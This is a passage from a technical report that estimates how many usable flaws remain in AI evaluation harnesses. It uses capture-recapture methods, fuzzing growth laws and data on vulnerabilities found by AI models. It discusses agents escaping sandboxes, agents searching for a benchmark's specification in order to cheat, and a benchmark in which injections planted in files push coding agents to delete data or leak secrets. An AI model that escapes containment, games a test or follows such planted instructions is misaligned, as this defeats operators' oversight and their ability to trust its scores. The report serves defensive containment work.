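Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed one such estimator while breaking codes in the Second World War. *Estimating and comparing microbial diversity in the presence of sequencing errors* (Chiu and Chao, 2016) explains why it works. Suppose a biologist has examined n animals, and f₁ species have appeared exactly once. If the next animal belongs to a new species, that species will have appeared exactly once among the n + 1 animals. The order of the animals makes no difference, so the chance that the last one is the only one of its species in the sample is about f₁ / n.

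The same reasoning applies to the 24 models that searched Conduit. Of the 265 root causes, 38 were each found by only one model, an average of about 1.6 per model. A 25th model of the same kind, with the same files and prompt, should add about 1.6 new ones.

Anne Chao's estimator for the number of unseen species can also be applied to flaws. Suppose the rare flaws are all equally hard to find and each turns up λ times on average. If the counts follow the Poisson distribution, the numbers of flaws that turn up zero, one and two times are in the ratio 1 : λ : λ²/2. The number never seen is then f₁² / (2f₂), where f₁ and f₂ are the numbers seen exactly once and exactly twice. When the number of runs, T, is small, this should be multiplied by (T − 1) / T. If some flaws are harder to find than others, the true number is higher on average, so Chao's estimate is best read as a lower bound. GLM-5.3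 found 78 root causes once and 82 twice, which with T = 2 gives 18.5 unseen. This is almost the same as the capture-recapture estimate and just as far from the true number.

*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied these estimators to software testing by treating each test input as an animal and each kind of program behaviour as a species. In one experiment, the fuzzer AFL tested an image-processing library for a week, and each distinct path through the code counted as a species. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, 447 paths had occurred exactly once, so the estimated chance that the next input would take a new path was about seven in a million.

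Böhme reports that the estimators performed well overall in tests on six programs, but the estimated totals in this example varied. Chao's formula gave about 6,370 paths after 12 hours and about 5,200 after 24. By the end of the week, AFL had found 5,392 and the formula gave 5,408, so the 12-hour estimate was probably too high and the 24-hour estimate was certainly too low. This may be because AFL builds new inputs from earlier ones that reached new code, whereas the formula is for random samples. An agent that learns from its failed attempts similarly departs from random sampling. Böhme also notes that the estimates cover only what the fuzzer can generate, and the same limit applies to an agent.

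### Repeat scans with unchecked findings

A study from the security company Snyk shows that Chao's formula is very sensitive to false alarms. In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0*, Tal, Kloos and colleagues (2026) ran five configurations of Claude models on ten small JavaScript programs, five times each. They compared the results with a reference list of 44 flaws from Snyk's own scanner. The models also reported 161 distinct findings that matched nothing on the list.

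| Runs in which the finding appeared | Unmatched findings |
|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 80 |
| 2 of 5 | 24 |
| 3 of 5 | 23 |
| 4 of 5 | 12 |
| 5 of 5 | 22 |

The formula gives 4/5 × 80² / (2 × 24), or about 107 further findings that no run had reported. Some of these may not be real flaws, because Tal and colleagues did not establish how many of the 161 reported findings were real. False alarms are probably most common among the 80 singletons, the findings that appeared in only one run. Because the formula squares the number of singletons, the estimate would fall to 27 if half of them were false and the other counts were right, and to seven if three quarters were false.

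Biologists have the same problem with DNA, since an error in reading a sequence can look like a new species seen once. Chiu and Chao's uncorrected estimate for the viruses in a sample of pig faeces was 62,057 kinds. When they replaced the observed number of singletons with a number predicted from the kinds seen two, three and four times, the estimate fell to 10,261. Their simpler formula, which uses only the findings seen two and three times, predicts at least 13 singletons in the Snyk data. Replacing the observed 80 singletons with 13 lowers Chao's estimate of unseen findings to about three.

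The other 67 singletons could be false alarms or real flaws that are very hard to find, and we can't tell which from the counts alone. Until somebody checks the singletons by hand, the estimate could be anywhere from about three to 107. The same caution applies to Echo's comparison of three models in the previous section, where the formula would add 167 unseen issues to the 121 reported.

A finding that recurs across runs may still be false. In one of the Snyk programs, models reported a SQL injection in all 25 runs, although the function only printed the query instead of sending it to a database. In another program, all 25 runs reported a SQL injection that was missing from Snyk's list but that Tal and colleagues think is probably real.

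Results can also be consistent across runs and still miss many flaws. Claude Opus 4.6 at its medium setting matched 25 flaws on the reference list and found all 25 in every run. Because there were no singletons, any of these estimators would estimate that it missed none, but its recall was only 68%. *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (Neef, Jungnickel and colleagues, 2026) tested models on known flaws in four WordPress plugins with five prompts. Google's Gemini 3.1 gave the same result in all three runs for 19 of the 20 combinations of plugin and prompt. In ten of those 19, it missed the flaw every time.

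### Mismatched and false findings

Matching errors can raise or lower the estimate. If Galea Curmi and Wilde had failed to recognise eight of GLM-5.3's 82 shared findings as the same, the estimated number missed would have risen from 18 to 29. If they had wrongly merged eight more pairs, it would have fallen to 10. They call matching the hardest part of scaling up their study.

Tal and colleagues used a stricter automatic rule for the unmatched findings, which treated two findings as the same only if they agreed on the model configuration, type of flaw, file and line. One flaw could therefore count five times, once for each configuration. A flaw that a model reported repeatedly would also turn into several singletons if the model cited a slightly different line each time.

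False findings usually make the estimated total too high, because they lengthen the lists without adding to the overlap. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) shows that if one list is complete and correct, the estimate is exactly the true total divided by the other list's precision, the share of its findings that are real. At 80% precision, the estimate is 25% too high. If both lists have 80% precision and their false findings never coincide, it is 56% too high.

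The same paper describes lists that overlap too little for a different reason. Two programs extracted citations from the same texts, one by label and the other by name. Only 21.4% of the citations found by label were also found by name, partly because an author who uses one form doesn't need the other. The small overlap made it seem that many citations were missing. Similarly, if two auditors divided a harness between them, their lists would overlap little, which would make it seem that many flaws were still undiscovered even if few were.

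Checking findings against an answer key is not always enough either, because the key may be incomplete. *Measurement Boundaries in LLM Financial Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports that in the first version of its test, some records had two real defects but the key listed only one. An auditor that correctly reported the other was penalized.

### Auditors that stop after a few findings

Geer mentions that design reviewers at Bell Labs once had a quota, with a minimum and a maximum number of faults to find per page. Language models often behave as if they had one too. In *Beyond Single Bugs* (Pushkar, Kumar and colleagues, 2025), Llama 3.3 identified 94% of the flaws in C files with one flaw each, but only 46% in files with nine. *MultiVulnBench* (Gupta, Pushkar and colleagues), a later version of the benchmark, found that every model gave a complete and correct list for fewer than 10% of the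 files with nine flaws.

These models are now old. Some of the drop may also be an artefact, because a language model inserted the flaws and may not have inserted all nine. Python was also an exception in the earlier version, where Llama's recall rose from 51% to 59%.

*Measurement Boundaries in LLM Financial Agent Evaluation* found a similar effect in newer models reviewing records of agents' actions rather than code. GLM-5 caught a rule violation in all 40 tool-use logs when it was the only defect, but in only 19 of the 40 when the log contained a second one, even though the prompt stated that there might be several. Recall fell in five of the six comparisons between one defect and two, and rose slightly in the sixth. In an earlier set of tasks, naming the rule to check raised GLM-5's recall from 32% to 93%. An operator could therefore ask a model to look for one kind of flaw at a time.

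Stopping early does not by itself bias the estimate, but reporting the same flaws in every run makes it too low. Suppose a file has nine flaws and each run reports four. If the model picks four at random each time, two runs will share about 1.8 on average, so the estimate will be about 4 × 4 / 1.8, or nine. If it reports the same four obvious flaws each time, the estimate will be four. Tal and colleagues' data are closer to the second case, since 134 of the 158 findings that matched the reference list appeared in all five runs. They also observed that models tended to report one example of a repeated flaw and leave out the others.

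### Six conditions for a reliable count

Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, tested whether capture-recapture could estimate how many AI agent actions were missing from every log, in a setting where the true number was known. In the main experiment, Theodoro temporarily shut down the programs that relayed two of the logs, so both logs lost records in the same outage. The 95% interval estimated from those two logs contained the true number in only 10 of 277 runs. Adding a different kind of record, the state of the system after the agents had finished, raised this to 269 of 277. Theodoro had excluded another 23 runs for technical faults, and counting them as failures changes the second result to 269 of 300.

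Theodoro concludes that the method needs six conditions. They concern logs, but each has a rough equivalent in a search for flaws.

| Condition for counting actions | Equivalent for counting flaws |
|---|---|
| No trusted counter already gives the total | Nobody has a complete list of the flaws |
| Exact identifiers link records of the same action | Auditors can tell when two reports describe one flaw |
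| At least two logs list every kind of action individually | At least two searches cover every part of the harness, including its settings, and list repeated flaws separately |
| One record is of a different kind | One search uses a different method, such as attacking the running harness instead of reading its code |
| That record shows the actions both logs lost as well as it shows the rest | The different method finds the flaws that the similar searches missed as easily as it finds the rest |
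| The margin of error allows for losses in blocks | The margin of error allows for a search that skips a whole file or component |

The fifth condition is probably the hardest for an audit to meet, because a subtle flaw is likely to be hard to find by any method. It is also the most dangerous to get wrong. When the logs in one of Theodoro's simulations lost a fifth more of the actions that the end-state record could not show, the share of intervals containing the true number fell from about 95% to 19%. The intervals became hardly any wider, so an operator looking only at the estimate would not have noticed the problem.

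Theodoro also cites *VSAT*, a 2026 preprint by Daishiro Hirashima that applies capture-recapture to security audits by language models. It treats each audit "lens" as a separate search and uses the overlap to estimate how complete the audit is. This design may not meet the method's conditions. If each lens concentrates on a different kind of flaw, the lists will overlap little and the estimated total will be too high. Using the same model for every lens will push the estimate down, because the model will tend to miss the same flaws each time, and the two errors may not cancel out.

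Geer recommended at least three independent penetration tests of the same target. For a harness, one model could review the code, a different model could attack the running system, and a person could check the network and permissions. These searchers would not all share the same search habits, but the estimate would probably still be too low.

### A search that finds nothing

If an audit finds no flaws, there is no overlap to count, but the number of failed attempts still limits how likely success can be. Suppose each run has the same chance p of finding a way to cheat or escape, and the runs are independent. The chance that all n runs fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this falls to 5%:

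(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3 / n

After 100 failed runs, the upper limit on the next run's chance of success is about 3%. But a 3% chance per run would still mean a 95% chance of at least one success in another 100 runs. An operator who plans 10,000 runs and wants the chance of any success to be below 5% would need about 600,000 failed runs first.

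The runs must also be independent. Neef and colleagues tested six models on a plugin called Responsive Lightbox, running each model three times with each of five prompts. The plugin had a known flaw that let attackers store malicious code on a website, and somebody had already published a working demonstration of it. None of the 90 reports identified the flaw. If the 90 attempts were independent, the limit would be 3.3%. But if each model either can or cannot detect this flaw, whatever the prompt, there were effectively only six attempts and the limit is 39%.

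Böhme's approach offers another check on a search that has found nothing. If auditors sort the runs by method of attack and outcome, the first success will be a new kind of run. The chance that the next run is a new kind is therefore an upper limit on the chance that it succeeds. Suppose 200 runs have all failed, and 30 of them used a method that no other run tried. The chance that the next run will try something new is about 15%, so the agents are still finding new methods. If all 200 had used the same few methods, more runs of that agent would probably add little.

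The 3/n limit applies only to a run with the same model, tools, budget and instructions. Even a better prompt can invalidate it. GLM-5.1 confirmed an average of 30.5 root causes per run in Conduit with a minimal prompt and 71.5 with a fuller one.

A stronger model can make a bigger difference. Galea Curmi and Wilde also gave models 21 C and C++ files, each with a known flaw. Composer-2.5 found the flaw in 17 files and Gemma in four, so only Composer succeeded on at least 13. An auditor could run Gemma 100 times on one of those 13 files, see it fail every time and correctly conclude that its chance of success was below about 3%. Composer could still find the flaw on its first attempt. Another 1,000 failed runs would lower the limit on Gemma's chance of success, but the auditor would still have no limit for Composer's.

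## How the number of usable flaws grows with agent capability

When an operator replaces a model like Gemma with a more capable one like Composer, the agent can use more of the flaws in the same harness. Predicting the increase requires estimating how hard the remaining flaws are to find. Researchers derived several growth laws for older search methods, and the large number of vulnerabilities reported in 2026 provides a first, rough test of them.

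### Flaws that exist and flaws an agent can use

Suppose that on a single attempt an agent has a chance pᵢ of finding flaw i and getting it to work. This chance rises with the agent's capability and may be zero for a weak agent. If the agent makes n independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is

qᵢ = 1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ

The expected number of usable flaws is the sum of these chances over all N flaws in the harness:

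U = q₁ + q₂ + … + q_N

Dividing U by N gives the average chance, which is the quantity e in the estimate from lines of code.

If success with one flaw has no bearing on success with another, the chance that the agent uses at least one is

P = 1 − (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂) … (1 − q_N)

Suppose a harness has five flaws, and an agent's chances of being able to use them are 10%, 10%, 20%, 20% and 40%. The expected number of usable flaws is 1.0, and the chance of at least one is 69%. For an agent with twice the chance on every flaw, the expected number is 2.0 and the chance of at least one is 95%.

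P depends on whether the flaws are independent, but U does not, because expected values add up either way. If all five flaws require the same skill, so that an agent that fails with the easiest also fails with the rest, P for the weaker agent falls from 69% to 40%. Agents that leave notes for later runs, as OpenAI's did, raise P.

Each pᵢ combines the chance of finding a flaw with the chance of turning it into a working exploit. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026) reports that OpenAI's model reproduced 1,724 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel and developed 948 working exploits that gain extra privileges. If each exploit used a different vulnerability, the model exploited 55% of those it reproduced. By comparison, attackers are known to have used 1.3% of AI-discovered vulnerabilities. Browser engines seem harder to exploit.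 Lbath and colleagues cite a comparison by Anthropic in which Claude Mythos Preview developed a complete exploit in 14% of attempts and GLM-5.3 in 12%.

### Why each new flaw costs more than the last

If an agent has a one in 1,000 chance of exploiting a flaw on each attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once is about 10% after 100 attempts, 63% after 1,000, and over 99.99% after 10,000. Exploiting a flaw can therefore go from unlikely to almost certain when the number of attempts grows a hundredfold. The total number of usable flaws grows more smoothly, because some flaws take more attempts to exploit than others.

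In *Fuzzing*, Böhme and Falk (2020) measured this growth for two popular fuzzers, which they ran on almost 300 open-source programs using more than four years of processor time. With 512 machines instead of one, finding the same bugs would take under a minute rather than nearly six hours. Finding new bugs required many more machines, since each doubling added only roughly the same number of bugs. On 25 programs that each contained a known vulnerability, a straight line against the logarithm of the number of machines explained 97% to 99% of the variation.

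To simulate more machines than they ran, Böhme and Falk divided the recorded time of each discovery by the number of machines they wanted to simulate. This assumes that machines can share their discoveries instantly, so real machines would do worse.

The proposed explanation is that flaws vary in difficulty over many orders of magnitude. In the simulation, each flaw is about half as likely to be found as the next easier one, so each doubling of effort uncovers about one more. The law fails if only one flaw is left or if all the flaws are equally hard.

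Böhme and Falk imagine that Google increases its fuzzing a hundredfold, finds five new critical bugs and fixes them. They put the chance that an attacker with twice as many machines as Google would find another at about 15% or less, but this seems to leave out a factor of five. The law gives 5 × log 2 / log 100, or 0.75 expected bugs, so the chance of finding at least one is about 53%.

Later work on fuzzing also found diminishing returns. *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025) cites a seven-day experiment in which the amount of code reached tended to grow logarithmically. *Raise or Check?* (2026) compared ways of deciding how much extra fuzzing to do. The strategy most likely to trigger a vulnerability needed about 680 sessions per vulnerability found, while the most efficient strategy needed 92.

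But even fuzzers do not always follow the logarithmic pattern. In Böhme and Falk's data, 64 machines covered no more of the network analyser Wireshark than eight did. Coverage of the library libxml2 rose unexpectedly partway through, and the results of three months of fuzzing followed two straight lines with different slopes. An auditor who extrapolated from the first line would have underestimated the later results.

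### Three growth laws

Lohn and Jackson (2022), in *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields*, use a formula that covers several kinds of growth. If C sets the initial rate of discovery and n is the number of attempts so far, the rate of new discoveries is

R = C × n^(−α)

The exponent α describes how quickly flaws become harder to find, and it determines how the total number found grows. If α is below 1, the total grows in proportion to n^(1−α), a power law. If α is exactly 1, it grows logarithmically. If α is above 1, it levels off, as it eventually must when the number of flaws is finite.

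Lohn and Jackson put α at 2 to 4 for simple fuzzers that learn nothing from earlier inputs, and at about 0.4 for the combined participants in a bug bounty programme. Böhme and Falk's fuzzers, which learn from earlier inputs, have an α of about 1. The growth law therefore depends on the searcher as well as the software, and an agent that reads code and tests ideas may resemble the bug bounty participants more than the fuzzers.

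Suppose an operator pays an agent to look for flaws in a harness, and it finds two with $1,000 and three with $2,000. The table shows how much the choice of law matters when each law is fitted to these results and extended to $20,000, a tenfold increase from $2,000. E is the budget in thousands of dollars, and the finite-stock law assumes that all flaws are equally hard to find.

| Law | Fitted formula | Usable flaws at $2,000 | Usable flaws at $20,000 |
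|---|---|---|---|
| Finite stock | 4 × (1 − 0.5^E) | 3 | 4.0 |
| Logarithmic | 2 + log₂ E | 3 | 6.3 |
| Power law | 2 × E^0.585 | 3 | 11.5 |

A better model that costs the same to run could produce the same increase in effective effort. If the model is ten times as likely to exploit each flaw on each attempt, and those chances are small, the effect is the same as making ten times as many attempts.

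All three laws fit the two audits perfectly, but their predictions differ by a factor of almost three. An operator would need results at much more widely spaced budgets to tell the laws apart. The power law's exponent (0.585) is close to that of the bug bounty programme (0.6), so it is not an extreme case.

### Public vulnerability records in 2026

Lbath and colleagues' analysis of the public CVE list up to the end of October 2026 is the broadest evidence on what happened when much more capable searchers arrived. Organisations published 89,749 records from January to October, up from 39,638 in the same months of 2025. The monthly count rose from 4,302 in January to 16,949 in October. From July to October, 56% of records had critical or high ratings, compared with 46% in 2025.

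A quadrupling of monthly finds is hard to explain with a logarithmic law and unchanged methods. Under that law, the number of new finds each month is proportional to the percentage by which total effort grew that month. Effort would have to grow by the same percentage every month to keep monthly finds steady, and that percentage would have to quadruple for monthly finds to quadruple. More plausibly, searchers gained better methods or moved to software that nobody had searched much before. Böhme and Falk point out that a little fuzzing finds most of the vulnerabilities in a program that nobody has fuzzed.

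Some of the rise also comes from changes in counting. Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026), in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*, explain that Mozilla used to group memory errors found by its own staff under one CVE and now publishes a separate advisory for each. They warn that CVE counts alone do not reliably measure security. Six organisations accounted for two thirds of the increase that Lbath and colleagues found, so a few such changes could visibly affect the total.

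The age of the bugs is more informative, because old bugs in widely used code have already survived many searches. In the last four months of the data, severe bugs known to be at least ten years old appeared at 6 to 11 times their 2025 monthly rate. Lbath and colleagues see no sign of exhaustion in this code, which is evidence that the stock of bugs is not close to running out, but it does not settle the older dispute about depletion.

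The increase in old, severe bugs is weaker evidence that searchers have begun to reach harder flaws, because most of it followed the general rise in records, and the share of old bugs rose by only 6 to 9 percentage points. The bug's age was known for most Linux kernel records but for only 2% to 3% of the others.

The time taken to fix vulnerabilities and the time taken to exploit them barely changed. In a sample from the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that reports vulnerabilities to vendors, the median time from report to fix was between 96 and 119 days each year from 2016 to 2026. For vulnerabilities that the US government listed as exploited within 90 days, the median delay from publication to listing was 2 to 5 days each year from 2022. The Star's *AI finding twice as many cyber flaws in 2026* (2026) cites a different measure from the security firm Recorded Future, the average time to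 exploitation, which fell from 72 hours to 24. The two measures may cover different attacks.

Lbath and colleagues suggest that attack times may have stayed flat because defenders kept pace with the extra findings, or because attackers are not yet using these models at scale. If the second explanation is right, the records provide little evidence about a harness, since an agent already inside one can be far more capable than the average criminal's tools.

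### Successive models on Firefox

Firefox allows a closer comparison because several models searched the same product within a year. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in two weeks, 14 of which Mozilla rated high severity. Mozilla fixed them in Firefox 148. According to Mozilla's statement in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (Schneier on Security, 2026), Firefox 150 fixed 271 vulnerabilities that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had found. In November, EconoTimes reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber had found another 81.

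Together the Claude models found 293 flaws, about 13 times as many as Opus 4.6 alone. Under a power law with the bug bounty exponent of 0.6, that increase would take about 75 times as much effective effort, which seems possible for a much better model with more computing time. Under a logarithmic law that added 22 flaws for every tenfold increase in effort, it would take more than a trillion times as much. A logarithmic law could fit the results only if each tenfold increase added far more flaws than the whole first search found.

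The 81 further vulnerabilities suggest that Mythos Preview had not found all the flaws. This is not conclusive, because Firefox's developers had changed the code since April and models from different companies tend to miss different flaws. The counts also leave out how much searching each model did, so they can't establish how the number of usable flaws grows with capability.

The size of the jump also depends on how flaws are counted. SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Finds 271 Firefox Vulnerabilities* notes that the advisory for Firefox 150 covered just over 40 CVEs and credited only three to Claude, and infers that many of the 271 were probably less severe. Part of the gap may exist because Mozilla groups internal finds. If the 22 flaws Opus 4.6 found were more serious on average, the thirteenfold increase overstates the growth in flaws that an attacker could use.

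### Better models and more searching

More people searched for vulnerabilities in 2026, and they had better models. Among CVE records that name a finder, Lbath and colleagues counted 2.6 times as many finders as a year earlier but only 2.1 times as many records. Records per finder therefore fell by about a fifth, so the additional finders alone could account for the increase in these records.

But 70% of the credits went to people who had never received one before. The newcomers' share had fallen every year from 2022 to 2025, when it was 51%. Better models probably made it possible for many of these newcomers to succeed. If so, growing capability caused part of the growth in searching.

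Direct measurements show that the models improved. Lbath and colleagues judged that in early 2024 language models mostly carried out single steps in a process that people had designed. By mid-2025, agents could find and confirm vulnerabilities in a given program without help, and by May 2026 Mythos Preview did so with expert-level accuracy in code that specialists had examined for years. On twelve security benchmarks, open-weight models matched closed models' scores about eight months later. An operator who estimates U for today's best closed model should therefore expect an open-weight model to reach a similar level within a year.

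The number of usable flaws an agent finds also depends on the software around the model. PPC Land's *The Firefox security harness that fixed 271 bugs* reports that Mozilla's early audits with GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 produced too many false alarms to be practical. Results improved when Mozilla gave models a system that could write and run test cases, because the system could discard any suspected bug that did not reproduce. Improvements to this system may explain some of the difference between model generations on Firefox.

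Greater speed and ability also have different effects over time. Lohn and Jackson compare a searcher ten times faster than the bug bounty participants with a more inventive one that starts at the participants' rate but has an α of 0.04 instead of 0.4. The lower α makes it much better at finding flaws after the easy ones have gone. By their formula, the participants would find about 107 vulnerabilities in a year, the faster searcher about 430 and the more inventive one about 280. The inventive searcher would overtake the faster one after a little over three years.

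A bigger compute budget mostly helps an agent find flaws that the model already has some chance of finding. In AISI's benchmark of sandbox escapes, agents succeeded more often when they had more compute. A better model can also raise pᵢ above zero for flaws that the agent previously had no chance of finding. According to SecurityWeek, Mozilla believes an elite human researcher could have found all 271 of the Firefox flaws that Mythos Preview found. If so, the model did not need abilities beyond those of the best human researchers, but it made their kind of search take far less effort.

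An operator can separate the effect of budget from the effect of agent capability by running one model at several budgets, then several models at the same budget, all on the same version of the harness.

### Must a harness be harder to break than its task?

Abdelnabi and colleagues argue that in a security evaluation the environment must be more secure than the target inside it. Their example is an agent that has to find a flaw in a well-checked cryptographic library while running in a container on an ordinary Linux system. The container may be much easier to break than the library. The argument can be set out in four premises and a conclusion:

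1. The agent can attack the harness as well as the target, and either may earn credit.
2. Attacking the harness takes the same skills as the task.
3. An agent will tend to succeed by the easier route.
4. The evaluation is useful only if some agents can do the task.
5. Therefore, if the harness is easier to break than the task, the agents that can do the task can also cheat, and a high score no longer shows that they did the work.

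The conclusion applies to the harness as a whole, which is a stricter standard than applying it to each flaw separately. Suppose an agent has a 20% chance of completing the task and a 1% chance of using each of 30 independent flaws in the harness. Each flaw is far harder to use than the task is to complete, but the agent has a 26% chance of using at least one. An operator who compared the task with each flaw separately would wrongly conclude that exploiting the harness was harder than completing the task.

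The premise about shared skills is strongest in cybersecurity, where Abdelnabi and colleagues call cheating and competence "expressions of the same underlying capability". It is much weaker for a translation test. A capable coding model might find the translation easy and still be able to escape from the container, even if escaping is harder than translating. To contain the agent, the harness must therefore withstand everything the agent can do, and the difficulty of the task gives only a minimum for how hard it needs to be to break.

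For scoring, it is more useful to compare the agent's ability with the task's difficulty, because an agent has less to gain by cheating on a task it can do easily. Some evidence suggests that agents turn to the harness after struggling with the task for a long time. Abdelnabi and colleagues mention BrowseComp, a benchmark that asks agents to find obscure information online. Agents there processed about 30 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) before they recognised the test and searched for its specification. If that pattern is common, harnesses need to be most secure for the hardest tasks.

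Difficulty is hard to compare directly, but cost is easier. Abdelnabi and colleagues also apply their spending test to the task. By this test, a score is more credible if agents can do the tasks for less money than agents told to cheat spent without succeeding. The test covers every route to cheating at once, so it avoids the mistake of judging flaws one at a time.

### Agents that could cheat but do not try

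One objection is that ability is not enough, since an agent must also be inclined to attack the harness. If it tries in a share r of runs and succeeds with probability P when it tries, the chance per run is r × P. Over m independent runs, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − r × P)ᵐ

Suppose an agent tries to escape in one run in 1,000 and succeeds half the time. Only 0.05% of its scores would be false, too few to matter much for a benchmark average. But over 10,000 runs, the chance of at least one escape would be 99%. The objection is therefore a good answer to worries about scores but not to worries about containment. Even at the rate of unauthorised access in Anthropic's July review (0.004% of runs), the chance over 10,000 independent runs would be about 35%.

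Abdelnabi and colleagues distinguish inner protections, which rely on the agent's restraint, from outer protections, which are built into the environment. They consider it a mistake for security benchmarks to rely on restraint, because these benchmarks are meant to measure how well an agent thinks like an attacker. Restraint lowers the risk, but a value of r from one model may not hold for the next, or for the same model with different instructions.

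### Defenders who use the same models first

Another objection is that defenders can run the best models on their own software and fix the flaws before attackers find them. Defenders already do this on a large scale. The Star reports that one Chrome update in 2026 fixed 433 vulnerabilities, 401 of them found by Google itself, compared with 11 fixed in the equivalent update a year earlier. Lbath and colleagues found that CVE records from vendors and projects for their own software rose 2.8-fold, while those from outside organisations rose 1.6-fold.

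The capability model shows how much such a search would help a harness. If an auditor makes D attempts with the same model that the agent will use, a given flaw escapes the audit with probability (1 − p)^D. The agent then finds it in A attempts with probability 1 − (1 − p)^A. Multiplying these and adding up over all the flaws gives the expected number that the agent can still use:

U(D + A) − U(D)

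In effect, the agent continues the search where the auditor stopped. The next table applies this to the earlier example, assuming the operator fixes everything the audit finds and the agent then spends $2,000 looking for a flaw it can exploit.

| Audit budget | Finite stock | Logarithmic | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | 75% | 63% | 78% |
| $20,000 | Almost 0% | 13% | 48% |

The percentages are the agent's chance of finding at least one remaining flaw. An audit that matches the agent's budget leaves a high risk under every law. With an audit ten times as large, the risk depends heavily on which law is true, and under the power law the agent still succeeds almost half the time. The operator also has to compare the audit's budget with the combined budget of all the runs. If 500 agents each spent $2,000 looking for a way out, they would spend $1 million in total and, under the logarithmic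 law, find between five and six flaws that the $20,000 audit had missed.

Finding a flaw first helps only if somebody fixes it. Google can fix Chrome itself, but other developers write much of a harness. Lbath and colleagues found that outside maintainers had fixed only 5% to 26% of the vulnerabilities that large programmes sent them in bulk, compared with 58% to 94% of those in smaller sets of carefully chosen reports. An operator who can't get a fix may have to remove the component or restrict access to it.

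A laboratory testing a new model also has to rely on the harness to contain that model before anyone has used the model to look for flaws. The laboratory can audit the harness beforehand with its previous model, but the audit will miss any flaws that only the new model can find. The laboratory could instead start by asking the new model to review the harness code with no tools or network access. The model would then have far less to attack, but it could not test whether the flaws it reports are real.

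## Hardening practices whose effects have been measured

An operator can also change a harness so that agents can exploit fewer of its flaws, including flaws that nobody has found. Security engineers recommend dozens of ways to do this, but an evaluator should lower an estimate because of a practice only if somebody has measured its effect.

An effect counts as measured here if flaws, exploits or hack rates were compared before and after a change, or between similar systems with and without it. A count of fixes, such as the 271 flaws Mozilla fixed in one version of Firefox, doesn't qualify because it doesn't show how many flaws were left.

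Lbath and colleagues graded the evidence for 15 mitigations proposed in response to AI systems that find vulnerabilities. A strong grade required a security result from large-scale use, such as fewer vulnerabilities, confirmed by a second organisation or by several years of data. A moderate grade required only a measured result on real software. Neither grade could be based on a vendor's report alone.

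| Grade | Mitigations |
|---|---|
| Strong | Memory-safe languages |
| Moderate | Smaller attack surface; scanning one's own code; AI-written patches with human review; automatic dependency updates; updates by default; compartmentalisation |
| Weak | Formal verification with AI; proof with each bug report; automatic checking of patches; least privilege; isolating systems that nobody can patch; several independent versions of a program; AI-based intrusion detection; restricted access to models |

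The standard for a moderate grade is fairly low. Automatic dependency updates met it because projects accepted 65% of them and only 3% broke the build, but neither figure shows that the updates reduced attacks. No study behind the grades tested a mitigation against an attacker that used a language model, so the grades may not apply to a harness that has to keep a language model contained.

### Memory-safe languages

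A program written in C or C++ can read or write memory outside the space that belongs to it. Memory-safe languages such as Rust prevent most of these errors. As Google wrote more of Android's new code in Rust, memory errors fell from 76% of the system's vulnerabilities in 2019 to below 20% in 2025.

A share can fall because other kinds of flaw become more common, so this drop doesn't directly measure the effect. For every 24 other flaws, there were 76 memory errors in 2019 and about six in 2025. If the number of other flaws stayed the same, memory errors fell by 92%.

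*Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) compares the density of memory-safety vulnerabilities in Rust with that in C and C++. Google's historical data show about 1,000 per million lines of C and C++, or one per thousand lines, which is the top of the range suggested earlier for new harness code. In roughly five million lines of Rust, Google had found one, which it fixed before release. That is 0.2 per million lines, a reduction Vander Stoep describes as more than a thousandfold.

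The Rust density is based on only one flaw, which is compatible at the 95% level with an expected number of up to 5.6, or 1.1 per million lines. That is still about 900 times lower than the density for C and C++. The age of the code is a bigger concern than the small sample, because people have had much longer to search the C and C++ code. But even if they had found only one in ten of the Rust flaws, the density would be 2 per million lines, or 500 times lower than for C and C++. This was also not a controlled experiment, because Google's engineers chose which components to write in Rust, but that choice is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

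Switching to Rust does not seem to have slowed the engineers down. Rust changes spent about 25% less time in code review than C++ changes, and engineers had to withdraw medium and large ones about a quarter as often.

A harness would gain less from memory-safe languages than Android did. Much of its own code is in Python, which is already memory-safe, so the benefit would come mainly from the kernel and other third-party components. If memory errors made up 37% of the flaws there, as Blessing and colleagues found in cryptographic libraries, removing all of them from a component with ten flaws would leave about six. Rewriting a grader in Rust would not stop it from accepting data from the agent's container without checking it.

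### Security settings switched on and off

*HarnessSecurity-Bench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) has the best controlled comparisons involving agents. It uses "harness" to mean the software around a coding agent, such as Claude Code or Codex CLI, which is roughly equivalent to the orchestrating code and tools of an evaluation harness. The researchers ran the same tasks on six of these products with each security setting on and off.

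The 23 tasks were ordinary coding jobs, but the researchers had planted malicious instructions in the files, web pages and tool descriptions the agent would read. A typical trap presented deleting data or uploading a secret as a routine part of the job. One set of automatic checks tested for the damage and another for the work the user had requested. Every product ran the same model, GLM-5.2, ten times for each combination of task and setting, for a total of 2,500 runs.

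| Control | Attack success without it | With it | Work completed without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of actions by a second model | 95.6% | 29.2% | 95.4% | 77.1% |
| Network isolation | 57.1% | 0.8% | 90.9% | 66.4% |
| List of permitted commands | 98.1% | 50.0% | 99.2% | 97.7% |
| Restricted file paths | 95.0% | 46.9% | 81.6% | 81.9% |
| List of forbidden commands | 41.7% | 1.3% | 94.6% | 99.8% |
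| Treating the project's files as untrusted | 75.3% | 40.3% | 100% | 80.0% |
| Permissions for external tools | 82.2% | 54.2% | 73.3% | 73.9% |
| Read-only mode | 8.3% | 0.8% | 69.8% | 35.8% |
| Filter for planted instructions | 26.7% | 23.3% | 85.0% | 83.1% |
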